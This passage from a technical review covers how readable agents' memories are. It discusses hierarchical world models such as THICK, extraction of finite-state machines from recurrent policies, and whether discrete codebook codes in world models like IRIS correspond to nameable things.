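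Pictures help only partly. THICK can generate a picture of the situation it predicts before the next change, and Gumbsch and colleagues consider such pictures easy for people to interpret, though they did not test this with outside viewers. In the ball-lifting task, the planner sometimes failed to produce a sensible picture. Each picture depends on z and the chosen label as well as on c. If a picture shows the agent opening a door, the context may contain a record of the key, or the model may only have learned that agents in that room usually end up at the door.

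### Gains and costs for the agent

DreamerV2 performed about the same in WandOfDeath and slightly better in VisualPinPadFour when it was given the context without a higher level, so the sparse memory itself seems to do little harm. But when Gumbsch and colleagues removed h and kept only c as memory, the agent failed to learn either task. The 16 numbers linked to visible events therefore supplement the 256 that nobody has read, but can't replace them. Even a complete description of the context might cover only a small part of what the agent remembers.

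The higher level is useful mainly when rewards are far away. Dreamer learns from imagined chains of 15 steps, which may end long before the reward. THICK Dreamer also jumps ahead to the next expected context change and estimates the value from there. It gives this estimate a weight of 0.1 and the usual one 0.9. It matched or beat DreamerV2 on all the MiniHack tasks, with a larger advantage in tasks with several subgoals. With 500,000 steps of exploration data, THICK Dreamer needed 120,000 further steps to reach a set level of reward in VisualPinPadFour, compared with 180,000 for Dreamer. In VisualPinPadFive it needed 260,000, compared with 360,000. The two did not differ in the version with three pads.

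THICK PlaNet searches for a good sequence of high-level actions, takes the first predicted situation as a subgoal and plans individual movements towards it. It earned higher rewards than PlaNet in the robot tasks with rare rewards or long horizons, and about the same in a short task with frequent rewards.

These gains took more computing time. THICK Dreamer runs lasted about 35 to 45 hours, compared with 15 to 20 for DreamerV2, though more detailed logging accounted for part of the difference. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robot manipulation, lists heavier computation and harder training as drawbacks of hierarchical world models. Still, simply making the model larger did not produce the same benefit in the two tasks where Gumbsch and colleagues tried it.

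### Other ways to find boundaries

Several later world models also have a slow upper level, but many of them update it at fixed intervals. Mittal, Mousakhan and colleagues (2026), in *Orbis 2*, describe THICK as the closest work to their driving model. Their model's upper level forecasts the coarse structure of the scene twice a second. *MHWA* (2026) also refreshes its slow context at a fixed interval by default. A fixed schedule is simpler and needs no sparsity weight, but a reader can't infer anything about what happened from the timing of an update.

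Other models detect boundaries from visible change. *From Observations to Events* (2026) counts how many predefined kinds of event occur in an observation at once. *HCLSM* (2026) trains a detector to respond to large changes in the model's internal state. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the detector marks two or three moments in each sequence of 16 frames, such as contact with the block. As with THICK's plots, these examples don't show how often the detector misses contacts or responds to something else.

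Iiyama, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SUNTA*, did measure both kinds of mistake. Their video model starts a new segment when its prediction error spikes, meaning that the encoder's distribution for z after seeing the image differs sharply from the distribution predicted beforehand. They scored the boundaries with F1, which combines the share of true boundaries found with the share of reported boundaries that are true. A perfect score is 1. Their method scored 0.984 on videos of a bouncing ball and 0.992 in a 3D maze, while the best of three other methods scored 0.639 and 0.577. They mention THICK but left it out of the comparison, so its F1 on these videos is unknown.

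The ball task suits their method well. The ball changes colour at every bounce, and the new colour depends on the sixth colour before it, which is hard for a simple model to predict, so the true boundaries are also the surprising moments. In other environments, surprise can fail to coincide with a change in what the model needs to remember. When an agent deliberately picks up a key, the result may be entirely predictable, so there is no spike in surprise, even though the model now has something to remember. A sudden flash of light would cause a spike but leave nothing worth storing. THICK's penalty is better suited to reading memory here, because it allows a change whenever storing something new improves later predictions.

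Psychologists also discuss where people divide experience into events. *The Metastable Mind* (2026), a review, describes two proposed causes of these boundaries, prediction error and change of context. It argues that the two accounts are compatible, since even an expected change of context requires a person to form new expectations. If so, neither spikes in prediction error nor changes in a sparse memory would be likely to find every boundary a person would name.

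Researchers have also begun to check high-level actions more directly. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) describes a robot with slow and fast hidden states and a set of abstract actions. Its experiments test whether different abstract actions lead to different predictions from the same starting point, and whether each action, when carried out, produces the outcome the model predicted. The second check would be valuable for THICK, because a clear picture of "grasping the ball" describes a label poorly if the robot then does something else.

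Daniš and Gumbsch continued THICK directly with thix, software that rebuilds the model on the code of DreamerV3. It includes a set-up for the video game *Pokémon Red*, which they adapted from *SENSEI* (2025), a method that uses large pretrained models to direct an agent towards interesting situations. Their example command trains a 25-million-parameter model for a million steps with a sparsity weight of 1. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of what the context records in that game. The game would be a demanding test because a player collects many items and meets many characters over a long period. A researcher could check each change in the context against the items and badges listed in the game's own memory.

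## Can a trained memory be rewritten as a finite-state machine?

A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for every state and input. If a researcher could rewrite a GRU's memory as a machine with a handful of states, a person could read the table instead of interpreting decimals. Unlike the timing of changes in THICK's context, the table would also show what each change leads to.

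*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out that every trained recurrent network is technically a finite-state machine, because computers store numbers with limited precision. But a memory of ten 32-bit numbers can have up to 2³²⁰ states, so extracting a machine means finding a far smaller one that behaves almost the same way.

### Clustering and queries

Most early work used networks that read a string of symbols and then accept or reject it. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned the memory of such a network into a machine roughly as follows:

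1. Divide the range of each memory number into equal intervals, so that the space of possible memories becomes a grid of cells. With two intervals per number, the memory (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) falls into cell (1, 0, 0).
2. Start from the network's initial memory, feed in each possible symbol and note which cell the memory lands in. Do the same from every new cell until no more appear.
3. Treat the cells as states, and merge states that no further input can tell apart.

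Their networks had 8 memory numbers, so dividing each number's range into two intervals gives 256 cells. With 50 numbers, there would be more than 10¹⁵. Later researchers often replaced the grid with clusters of similar memories, which requires choosing the number of clusters. If the clusters are too coarse, the same symbol can lead from one cluster to two different ones. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls this conflict usual. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) resolves it by keeping the most common transition for each symbol and splitting states where necessary. As a reason to expect clusters, it cites Casey's 1996 proof that if a network robustly learns a language that a finite-state machine can recognise, its memory space must be organised to match that machine.

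*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) builds the machine mainly from the network's answers to queries. It uses L*, an algorithm that learns a machine from two kinds of query to a teacher, which here is the trained network. The first kind tests whether the network accepts a particular string, and L* constructs the smallest machine that fits the answers. The second tests whether this machine is equivalent to the network.

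Nobody can check every string, so Weiss and colleagues compare the proposal with a coarse map of the network's memory, which starts with just one region. When the proposal and the map classify a string differently, the network's output for that string shows which one is wrong. If the proposal is wrong, the procedure gives the string to L* as a counterexample. If the map is wrong, the procedure splits one of its regions in two. The final machine therefore has only states that some actual input required.

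This method recovered the correct machines for seven standard test languages from GRUs with two layers of 100 numbers, taking under two seconds for each language. On other networks, the grid method with two intervals ran for 1,000 seconds without finishing, and the incomplete machines it produced often had more than 60,000 states.

The queries also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the method found that it accepted the invalid address "25.net". After 178 seconds L* produced a 134-state machine whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could represent what this network had learned. No finite-state machine can recognise all balanced brackets, because each one can track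 nesting only to a fixed depth.

### Quantised bottleneck insertion

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) extended extraction to agents' networks, which have to choose an action at every step and may observe images instead of symbols from a short list. The goal was a Moore machine, in which each state has one fixed output, here an action. The networks are policies, which choose actions directly and do not predict future observations as a world model does.

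The method starts with a trained GRU agent and takes five steps.

To collect data, the researchers run the agent and save its memory h and the features f that it computes from each observation. For Atari games, they let the trained agent act for a random number of steps and then mix in random actions so that the data covers more situations.

**Train two autoencoders.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses a vector and then rebuilds it. One learns to rebuild h and the other f, and each has a narrow middle layer whose units can only be −1, 0 or 1:

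b(x) = D(quantise(E(x)))

Here E compresses, D rebuilds, and "quantise" rounds each unit to the nearest allowed value. Koul and colleagues call this a quantised bottleneck network. With an ordinary tanh function, units would rarely settle at 0, because tanh is steep there. They use

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

which has a slope of zero at x = 0, so a range of inputs rounds to 0. Training gets past the rounding with the straight-through estimator that GateL0RD also uses.

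The autoencoder for h is inserted between the GRU's output and its input at the next step, and the one for f between the features and the GRU. Everything the agent remembers then has to pass through a code made of −1s, 0s and 1s. If both autoencoders rebuilt their inputs perfectly, the agent would behave exactly as before.

When performance drops, the researchers fine-tune the altered network to reproduce the original network's probabilities for every action. This was more stable than training it only to pick the same action.

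The researchers run the altered network and record each memory code, the observation code that followed, the next memory code and the action. These records fill a table with one row per memory code and one column per observation code. A standard algorithm then merges rows to get the smallest machine that agrees with the table. The researchers also merge observation codes that always have the same effect.

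Koul and colleagues first tried this on small artificial tasks for which they knew the right answer. The agent has to name a hidden mode at every step. In one task the observation always reveals the mode, in another it never does, so the agent has to count steps, and in the third it reveals the mode only when a new one begins. The method found the exact minimal machine in 11 of 12 combinations of task and bottleneck size.

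### A machine that a person can name

The best example is grammar 5 of the Tomita grammars, a set of seven test languages. It accepts a string of zeros and ones if the string contains an even number of each. Koul and colleagues trained a GRU with a memory of ten numbers to recognize these strings, and it classified all 100 test strings correctly. With a bottleneck of 16 units, the memory took 316 different codes.

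Minimisation can begin by dividing the codes according to action, with "accept" codes in one group and "reject" codes in the other. It then looks at where each symbol leads. From some reject codes, a 0 leads to the accept group. From others a 1 does, and from the rest neither symbol does. The reject group therefore splits into three. Checking again produces no further splits, because all codes in a group now lead to the same groups. The 316 codes have become four states:

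| State | Zeros so far | Ones so far | Action | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Even | Even | Accept | B | C |
| B | Odd | Even | Reject | A | D |
| C | Even | Odd | Reject | D | A |
| D | Odd | Odd | Reject | C | B |

The string 0110 takes the machine from A to B, D, B and back to A, so the machine accepts it. Anyone can check the whole table in a minute, and it is correct for strings of any length. Each state also has an obvious meaning in terms of "odd" and "even", although nobody gave the network or the algorithm those words.

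Before minimisation, each of the four facts had about 79 codes on average, so the codes would have failed half of the one-to-one test. The GRU's memory after "0" presumably differs a little from its memory after "011", and the bottleneck preserves some of these differences even though they don't affect the answer.

The same procedure worked badly with a bottleneck of 8 units. The altered network was right on 95% of strings, or 96% after fine-tuning, and its 192 codes shrank only to 115 states, about 29 times as many as in a perfect machine. The GRU itself made no mistakes on the test strings, so the errors came from the compression. Minimisation has to preserve these errors along with the correct behaviour. If one code for "odd zeros, even ones" leads to the wrong state after some symbol, it can't merge with the codes that lead to the right one. Someone who had tried only this smaller bottleneck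 might have concluded that the GRU's memory was too complicated to understand.

### Six Atari games

Nobody knew beforehand which finite-state machine an Atari agent's memory should match. Koul and colleagues trained agents on six games, using a GRU with a memory of 32 numbers, and tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes on each game. The table gives the range of results across the four combinations.

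| Game | Score of original agent | Score with bottlenecks | Memory codes | States after minimising | Observation symbols after minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 or 49 | 24 or 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
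| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

In the three-state machine for Pong, each observation symbol leads to the same state whatever the current state is, so Koul and colleagues conclude that this agent needs no memory. The Freeway agent always moves up. The Bowling machine has only one observation symbol, so nothing on the screen affects its actions. It plays a fixed opening and then repeats a fixed loop. This would be hard to discover by watching the Bowling agent play, so people can learn something new about an agent even from a machine with unnamed states.

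The autoencoders rebuilt some rare moments poorly, which lowered the scores in Breakout and Space Invaders. After clearing the first board in Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The original agent does so, but the altered one waits until time runs out. This error is worrying for anyone who wants to read a memory, because picking up a key is also rare and affects everything after it.

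Koul and colleagues did not try to fully analyze what the states mean in any Atari game. A table with 8 states and 30 observation symbols is short, but a reader also has to find out what each symbol stands for, and one symbol can cover many different images.

### What minimisation hides

Two years later, Danesh and colleagues, including Koul and Fern, reported that they found it very hard to learn more from such minimal machines. They show four Pong frames that lead to the same state but look like quite different situations to a person. Minimisation merges states whenever the table allows it, regardless of what they mean.

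Minimising the machine can mislead readers about how the agent uses its memory. Suppose an agent patrols a room by repeating "forward, forward, turn". It sees a door after the first step, a window after the second and a wall after the turn. The unminimised machine has three states in a ring, and its memory alone determines what comes next. The two "forward" states were never recorded with the same observation, so the algorithm can merge them. The smaller machine has one state for "forward" and another for "turn", and it moves from the first to the second when the window appears. A reader would conclude that the agent watches for the window, although the original machine only counted steps.

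The same effect appears in Danesh and colleagues' results. They call a state a decision point if the next state depends on the observation. Before minimisation, one of their Boxing machines had 1,274 states and no decision points. Afterwards it had 19 states, all of them decision points.

Blank entries in the table make such merges possible. The three-state Pong machine came from 373 memory codes and 372 observation codes, so its table had 138,756 entries, and play can have filled only a small part of them. The algorithm was designed for incomplete tables and may fill a blank with whatever gives the smallest machine. The blanks also weaken the claim that the Pong agent needs no memory. If most observation codes occurred with only one memory code, each of them always led to the same state, whether or not the agent needed memory.

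Danesh and colleagues therefore keep the original states and simplify only the drawing of the machine. They replace each unbranched chain of states with a single arrow labeled with the chain's length, unroll loops that the agent goes through only once, combine parallel arrows, and shorten the stretches at the beginning and end of a game when actions have no effect. The remaining states are mostly decision points. For each decision point, a second tool takes two observations that lead to different branches and marks the pixels that account for the difference between their codes.

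Finally, they test whether a decision matters. They remove the least-used branch at a decision point, redirect the machine to the most-used one, and let it play. If the machine scores about as well as before, they leave the branch out.

In Pong, one machine with 384 states effectively had a single decision point, which the agent reached once per round and which led to one of three loops. The two sample frames looked almost identical, but the machine branched on a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Removing all but one of the branches left the score at 21. Someone who saw only the highlighted ball and paddles would probably have thought the agent was following the ball.

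The same happened in all seven Atari games they studied. After pruning, no machine had any decision points left, and none scored lower than before. Agents trained with a stronger learning algorithm gave the same result. Koul and colleagues had concluded from a minimal machine that their Boxing agent used both memory and observations. But Danesh and colleagues' Boxing machines never branched on an observation, even before pruning.

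The games were deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same game, and a fixed list of actions could win. This limits what we can learn about memory from the machines. If the key is always in the same place, an agent can reach it at step 3 and open the door at step 6 by counting steps, without remembering the key. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, different episodes passed through mostly different states, and the machines were no longer easy to analyse. The researchers can't say whether the quantisation failed or the agents had memorised a large number of separate action sequences.

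Three simulated control tasks with random starting positions gave mixed results. For Cart Pole, the pruned machine mainly moves between "push left" and "push right", switching when the pole's speed crosses a threshold. The machine for Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that has to swing upwards, is about as simple. But the observations in both tasks already include all positions and speeds, so the agent has nothing hidden to remember. The clearest machines in the study therefore describe how the agent reacts to its current observation.

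In the third task, Lunar Lander, pruning reduced one machine only from 195 decision points to 184, and Danesh and colleagues could not describe it concisely. Minimisation cut two Lunar Lander machines to 41 and 19 states, but their scores fell from 180.4 to 165 and from 204.9 to 147. An equivalent machine would score the same apart from chance, so the algorithm had probably filled some blanks in ways that did not work for new landings.

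*A²* (Lu and Liu, 2019) did involve a hidden factor. It adapted the bottleneck method to a GRU controller for an underwater platform that has to hold its position against forces stronger than its thrusters. The controller has to infer these forces because it does not observe them. The extracted machine was too large to interpret, so Lu and Liu kept only the states that occurred under many different patterns of disturbance. In about 70% of test episodes, the controller cycled between some of these states, each of which corresponded to thrusters at their limit. This describes a recurring behavior of the controller, but Lu and Liu write that they still can't fully understand the network.

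### Does the machine describe the network or the procedure?

Koul and colleagues extracted a 33-state machine from their Bowling agent using a 64-unit memory bottleneck, and a 24-state machine using a 128-unit bottleneck. Both scored 60. Both machines have only one input symbol, so each plays a fixed sequence of actions. Any such sequence has exactly one smallest machine, so if the minimisation worked correctly, the two machines play different sequences and at most one can match the original agent action for action.

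Danesh and colleagues trained their own Bowling agent, which also scored 60, and obtained one minimal machine with 5 states and 19 observation symbols and another with 4 states and 12 symbols. The earlier machines each had one observation symbol. The number of states therefore depends partly on how the procedure divides information between memory codes and observation codes, so a small number of states doesn't prove that the memory is simple.

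Omlin and Giles already acknowledged in their abstract that their algorithm can extract different machines from the same network. Koul and colleagues regard insertion as an improvement because the machine becomes part of the network instead of a separate imitation. That is true only of the altered network. In Breakout, the agent that the machine describes scores at most 423, and people may want to understand the original agent, which scores 773.

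Agreement between settings is better evidence. For five of the seven Tomita grammars, both bottleneck sizes produced a perfectly accurate machine with the same number of states. This would be hard to explain if the states were artifacts of the procedure. A researcher could run a similar check on an agent without knowing the right answer. They could run the same 1,000 episodes through machines extracted with different settings and measure how often the machines put the same pairs of moments into one state.

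*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) removes the bottleneck. It studies networks that track whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even as they read it, and it defines each state as the exact memory vector after a string. This normally gives a new state for every string. But if enough strings lead to the same vector, every transition eventually goes to a state that already exists, and the machine becomes finite. The network then determines the number of states, so the researcher has no setting to choose.

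### Verifying a controller without reading it

Much of the later work uses extraction to prove things about an agent without naming the states. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) inserted a three-valued bottleneck into recurrent policies for partially observable tasks. They combined the extracted machine with a finite model of the environment, then used a program called a model checker to calculate the exact probability that the agent would reach its goal.

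One of their examples shows why the agent needs memory. The agent has to reach a goal from three places that all look blue. A controller with one memory state that always moves up succeeds with probability 1/3, well below the required 0.9. A controller with two memory states can try "up" and then "down", which is enough to meet the requirement.

When a controller fails the check, the model checker identifies the situations responsible. If the controller's choices in those situations are close to random, Carr and colleagues train the network on more data from them. If the choices are consistent but wrong, they allow the controller more memory states.

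In a grid with 625 cells, the extracted controller had 16 memory states and an expected cost of 35.32, compared with 531.05 for a controller with a hand-designed memory structure. Two standard planning programs ran out of memory on this grid. Carr and colleagues describe their results as within 2% of the optimum, but on two medium-sized tasks the best planning program found solutions with 8 to 9% lower expected cost. Carr and colleagues do not say what any of the 16 memory states stands for.

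A proof of this kind covers the extracted controller in the modelled environment. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) notes that guarantees in general apply to the model, not the actual system. *Differentiable Exact Learning* also limits its proofs to the extracted machines and lists extra conditions under which they carry over to the neural network. The simplest solution is to discard the network and use the extracted machine as the agent.

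In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) do this on a larger scale. They train a recurrent policy, extract a finite-state controller that imitates it and calculate the controller's exact value. In a version for uncertain environments, they find the environment in which the controller does worst, train the network on it and extract a new controller. They report better results than existing planning programs on problems with many states. Both extraction methods treat the network as a black box, so a state in the controller need not correspond to anything in the network's memory.

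Other recent work extends the older methods. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* revives clustering, which earlier studies had mostly used to understand networks, and uses it to build machines that turn one string into another. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles very large or infinite sets of input symbols, which would help with agents that receive measurements instead of letters. Its evaluation begins with the Tomita grammars.

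None of these studies extracted a machine from the memory of a world model. Such a machine would probably be larger than a policy's, because each state would output a prediction instead of an action. A policy's machine can merge "has the key" with "has no key" if the agent would act the same way in both cases from then on, but a world model's machine has to keep them separate if they lead to different predictions at the door. Its states would therefore reveal more about hidden factors, but it would need a separate state for every combination of them. Ten independent yes-or-no facts would require 1,024 states, though a person could easily read the same memory as a list of ten answers.

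## Do the discrete codes of world models stand for things a person can name?

DreamerV2 represents each moment partly with 32 categorical variables, each of which takes one of 32 classes. Each choice takes 5 bits, so the whole code takes 160 bits and has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. An agent that saw a billion frames would use at most a billion of these values. Nobody could write a dictionary with an entry for every possible value, so the code isn't readable just because it is finite.

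A person wouldn't need that dictionary if each class had its own meaning. The 32 variables have 1,024 classes in total, and 1,024 short descriptions would fit in a booklet. Class 7 of variable 12 might always mean "a door is in view", for example, and a reader could look up the 32 current classes one by one. The readability of a discrete code therefore depends mostly on whether each class keeps the same meaning wherever it occurs.

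The other way to get a short dictionary would be to give each whole situation a single code. *LpWM* includes a proof that this can work in principle. If one divides the possible states of a smoothly behaving environment into small enough cells and gives each cell a code, a table of which code follows which can predict the next state to any precision. But for a state made of d quantities, halving the guaranteed error takes 2ᵈ times as many codes. That is 16 times as many for a cart and pole, which has four quantities, and about a million times as many for a scene with twenty. Practical models therefore describe each moment with a combination of codes.

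### Vector quantisation

Many discrete world models get their codes by vector quantisation, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a finite list of vectors that the model usually learns. An encoder turns the image into a vector x, and the model passes on

Q(x) = the code cᵢ for which ‖x − cᵢ‖² is smallest

With a codebook of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (0.8, 0.3) has squared distances of 0.73, 0.13 and 1.13 to the three codes, so the model replaces it with (1, 0). During training, codes move towards the vectors they replace, and a penalty pulls the encoder's vectors towards their codes. A model usually encodes one image as several vectors. IRIS, a world model that predicts sequences of codes with a transformer, uses 16 vectors for an Atari frame and a codebook of 512, which allows 2¹⁴⁴ combinations. (Dreamer has no codebook, since it draws its classes directly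 from the encoder's probabilities.)

Van den Oord and colleagues introduced the method to neural networks in 2017 with an image model called the VQ-VAE. In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, White and Machado (2023) note that the VQ-VAE could capture the layout of walls in a 3D environment with as little as 27 bits. One might expect a model that has to describe every image with the same few hundred codes to use them like words, with one for grass and another for water.

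The original paper didn't claim that the codes stand for things a person can name, but several later papers suggested that they do. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, point out that these later papers rarely measured how interpretable their codes were. They found no earlier study of the question for world models.

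### What discrete codes improve

There are good reasons to use discrete codes even if nobody can read them. Meyer and colleagues trained small world models on a million random steps in simple grid worlds, including one with a key and a locked door. Each model predicted the next code from the current code and the action, with no memory of earlier steps. The researchers then compared 10,000 episodes that each model generated with 10,000 real ones.

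Models with continuous codes had trouble predicting that the agent would pick up the key or go through the door, both of which are rare in random play. Models with discrete codes predicted these events better, but the advantage disappeared once the world models were large enough. Discrete codes therefore mainly help when a model is too small for its environment.

A second experiment suggests that the benefit doesn't come from discreteness as such. Meyer and colleagues gave world models codes from the same VQ-VAE, either as codebook vectors, which are lists of decimals, or as one-hot lists, which have a single 1 at the position of the chosen code. Both forms contain the same information, but the models predicted much more accurately with the one-hot lists.

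Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, reached the opposite conclusion about the two forms for simulated robots. Their discrete codes also let agents learn from less data than continuous ones did, but the agent failed to learn when the part of the model that predicts the next state used one-hot lists. A robot's positions and speeds have an order, and codebook vectors can reflect it by placing neighbouring values near each other, while one-hot lists are all equally far apart. Meyer and colleagues used grid worlds, where many facts are either true or false, which may explain why they preferred one-hot lists.

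A short codebook can also be of little help to a reader, as in the model of Scannell and colleagues. It has only 15 codes, taken from a fixed grid, but it uses 512 at a time, with repeats. When the agent plans, it feeds the model weighted averages of codes, which may not match any entry in the codebook. Neither study tested whether a person could tell what a code means.

### 512 codes in Crafter

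Eaton and colleagues tested this. They trained IRIS, with a 512-code codebook, on Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game in which an agent gathers materials and keeps an inventory. They then recorded 127,434 steps from 714 episodes.

To find out what each code responded to, the researchers used Grad-CAM, which scores how strongly each part of an image influenced a chosen value inside a network. They applied it to one code at a time, masking the others, and got a heatmap over the image for each code in use. They dropped the roughly 90% of heatmaps that contained only zeros. The remaining 205,231 covered 477 of the 512 codes.

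From each heatmap they cut out the high-scoring regions and discarded very small ones. If a code means "water", its crops should all show water. To measure this, they used ResNet50, an image network trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, to turn each crop into a vector. For each code they averaged the vectors of its crops and calculated how similar each vector was to that average. They did the same with crops chosen at random.

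Most codes were barely more consistent than the random crops, and Eaton and colleagues concluded that at best a handful were consistent. They plotted the crops for ten of the most consistent codes. Only a few codes had crops that formed tight clusters, and some had crops that formed several clusters, which suggests that those codes have more than one meaning.

The few good codes are easy to name. One focused on stone, another on grass, a third on water, and code 46 on the numbers that show what is in the inventory. Even so, one of these codes had image crops that didn't fit its apparent meaning. The most frequent code made up barely more than 1% of all codes used, so the shortage of good codes wasn't due to a few overused codes having to cover everything.

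The heatmaps for a given code tended to cover the same part of the image, especially for frequent codes. Some codes may therefore be tied more closely to a place on the screen than to an object. Crafter always shows the inventory in the same place, so even the success of code 46 may be partly due to the inventory's position.

Eaton and colleagues attribute the result to the model's training and its encoder. Training rewards an accurate picture of the whole scene, which the decoder builds from all the codes together, so the model does not need to put the water in one code and the grass in another. The encoder is also deep enough that each of its vectors depends on the entire image.

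### How much does the Crafter result prove?

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that vector quantisation alone makes codes meaningful. But the study examined one world model in one game, so we can't infer from it how often codebooks are readable.

The method could also miss some meanings. Standard Grad-CAM keeps positive influences and sets negative ones to zero, so an empty heatmap doesn't prove that a code had no effect. Eaton and colleagues dropped 90% of the heatmaps, which left most uses of the codes unexplained. A code for something spread over the whole screen, such as nightfall, is also hard to recognise from a crop. And because they examined each code separately, they could miss a clear meaning that two codes have only together. They did look for codes that occur together, but rarely found additional interpretable examples that way.

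ResNet50 adds another source of error. It was trained on photographs, whereas Crafter's images are small and made of simple drawn tiles. If the network represents most of these crops as similar, real differences between codes will look small. However, it did identify some codes as consistent, and Eaton and colleagues reached the same conclusion by looking at the crops directly.

A researcher could test this more directly, without either tool, because the game's program stores which material is on every square. They could calculate how well each code predicts the material in each part of the image, and compare the result with that for shuffled codes. They could also check whether a code that seems to mean "water" ever occurs when there is no water.

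### How can a fact be decodable if no code stands for it?

A later study of IRIS seems to suggest the opposite. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained probes on IRIS and on DIAMOND, a world model that generates frames by gradually removing noise and has continuous internal values. The probes learned to predict facts such as the ball's position, using 10,000 frames from each of two Atari games, Breakout and Pong.

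The table shows the best results for Breakout. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear probe | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
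| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The results for the paddle and the game score are weak evidence about the models, because a linear probe can read both from the pixels. The ball is a better test. Its horizontal position is much easier to read from both models than from the pixels, though the result for its vertical position is uncertain. In Pong, which has a simpler picture, linear probes scored 0.97 on the ball's position for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

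Linear probes don't work everywhere in DIAMOND. In one of its later layers, a linear probe scored −0.27 on the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, while a nonlinear one scored 0.91. In IRIS, a probe on the part that produces the codes scored 0.83, and the transformer raised this by only 0.02. Most of what the probe reads about the ball is therefore present before the transformer uses any earlier frames.

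Both findings can be true because a probe may combine all the codes, while Eaton and colleagues examined them one at a time. Suppose a model describes an image with two codes, each with the value 0, 1 or 2, and the ball's column is their sum. A linear probe can add the values and always get the column right. But when the first code is 1, the ball can be in column 1, 2 or 3, and column 2 can be 0 + 2, 1 + 1 or 2 + 0. The column can therefore be decoded perfectly even though neither code matches it one to one in either direction. The games also differ, since Breakout has one ball and one paddle, while Crafter has many kinds of object.

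*OpenGaFF* (2026) labels objects in 3D scenes and is not a world model, but its figures show such a mixture. In an earlier method's codebook, one entry responded to a red apple, a green apple and parts of the background. *OpenGaFF* uses a different design, and each of its example entries responds to one object, such as a green toy chair. These examples come from a single scene, but they suggest that whether an entry stands for one object depends more on the design around the codebook than on having a codebook.

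Results from language models are also somewhat encouraging. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) tested codebooks on twelve combinations of model and dataset. Sentences with the same label shared between 2.10 and 7.56 times as many codes as sentences with different labels and similar vocabulary. The codes therefore carry information about the labels, but sentences could share codes even if individual codes don't have a single meaning.

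Zhang also changed IRIS's internal values. He took the direction that a probe uses to read a fact, such as the ball's horizontal position, and pushed the values in the middle of the transformer along it:

h′ = h + αŵ

Here h is the internal vector, ŵ is the probe's direction, and α sets the size of the push. Larger pushes changed the predicted codes more, with correlations of at least 0.96. At α = 40, pushing along the paddle's direction changed predictions about 16 times as much as pushing along the ball's.

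Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses these directions. But he measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. A large shift in almost any direction would probably change a network's predictions more than a small one, and he describes no comparison with random directions.

He also replaced the codes at each of the 16 positions in turn. In Breakout, replacing the code at the position that covers the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted codes. This shows which part of the picture most affects the predictions, but not what any particular code there means.

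### Codes that match the states of a machine

The best evidence that codes can have single meanings comes from an artificial task. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added codebooks to trained transformers, then trained the models further to work with the codes. (Koul and colleagues similarly inserted a quantised bottleneck into a trained GRU.) At each codebook, the network replaces its internal vector with the sum of the k most similar codes, or with the single most similar code when k = 1.

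Tamkin and colleagues generated sequences from a finite-state machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, the machine moves to one of ten others, chosen at random. The transformer receives the state numbers one digit at a time and predicts the next digit.

Some codes were active at particular states. Code 2543 in one layer, for instance, was active at the 0 in "40". On average, when one of these codes was active, the sequence was in the matching state 97.1% of the time. The best individual neurons reached only 70.5% when set to detect the same share of each state's occurrences as the codes did. A layer had just 128 neurons to represent 100 states and several hundred combinations of a state and the following digit, so individual neurons had to represent more than one of these, while the codebook could represent them with separate codes.

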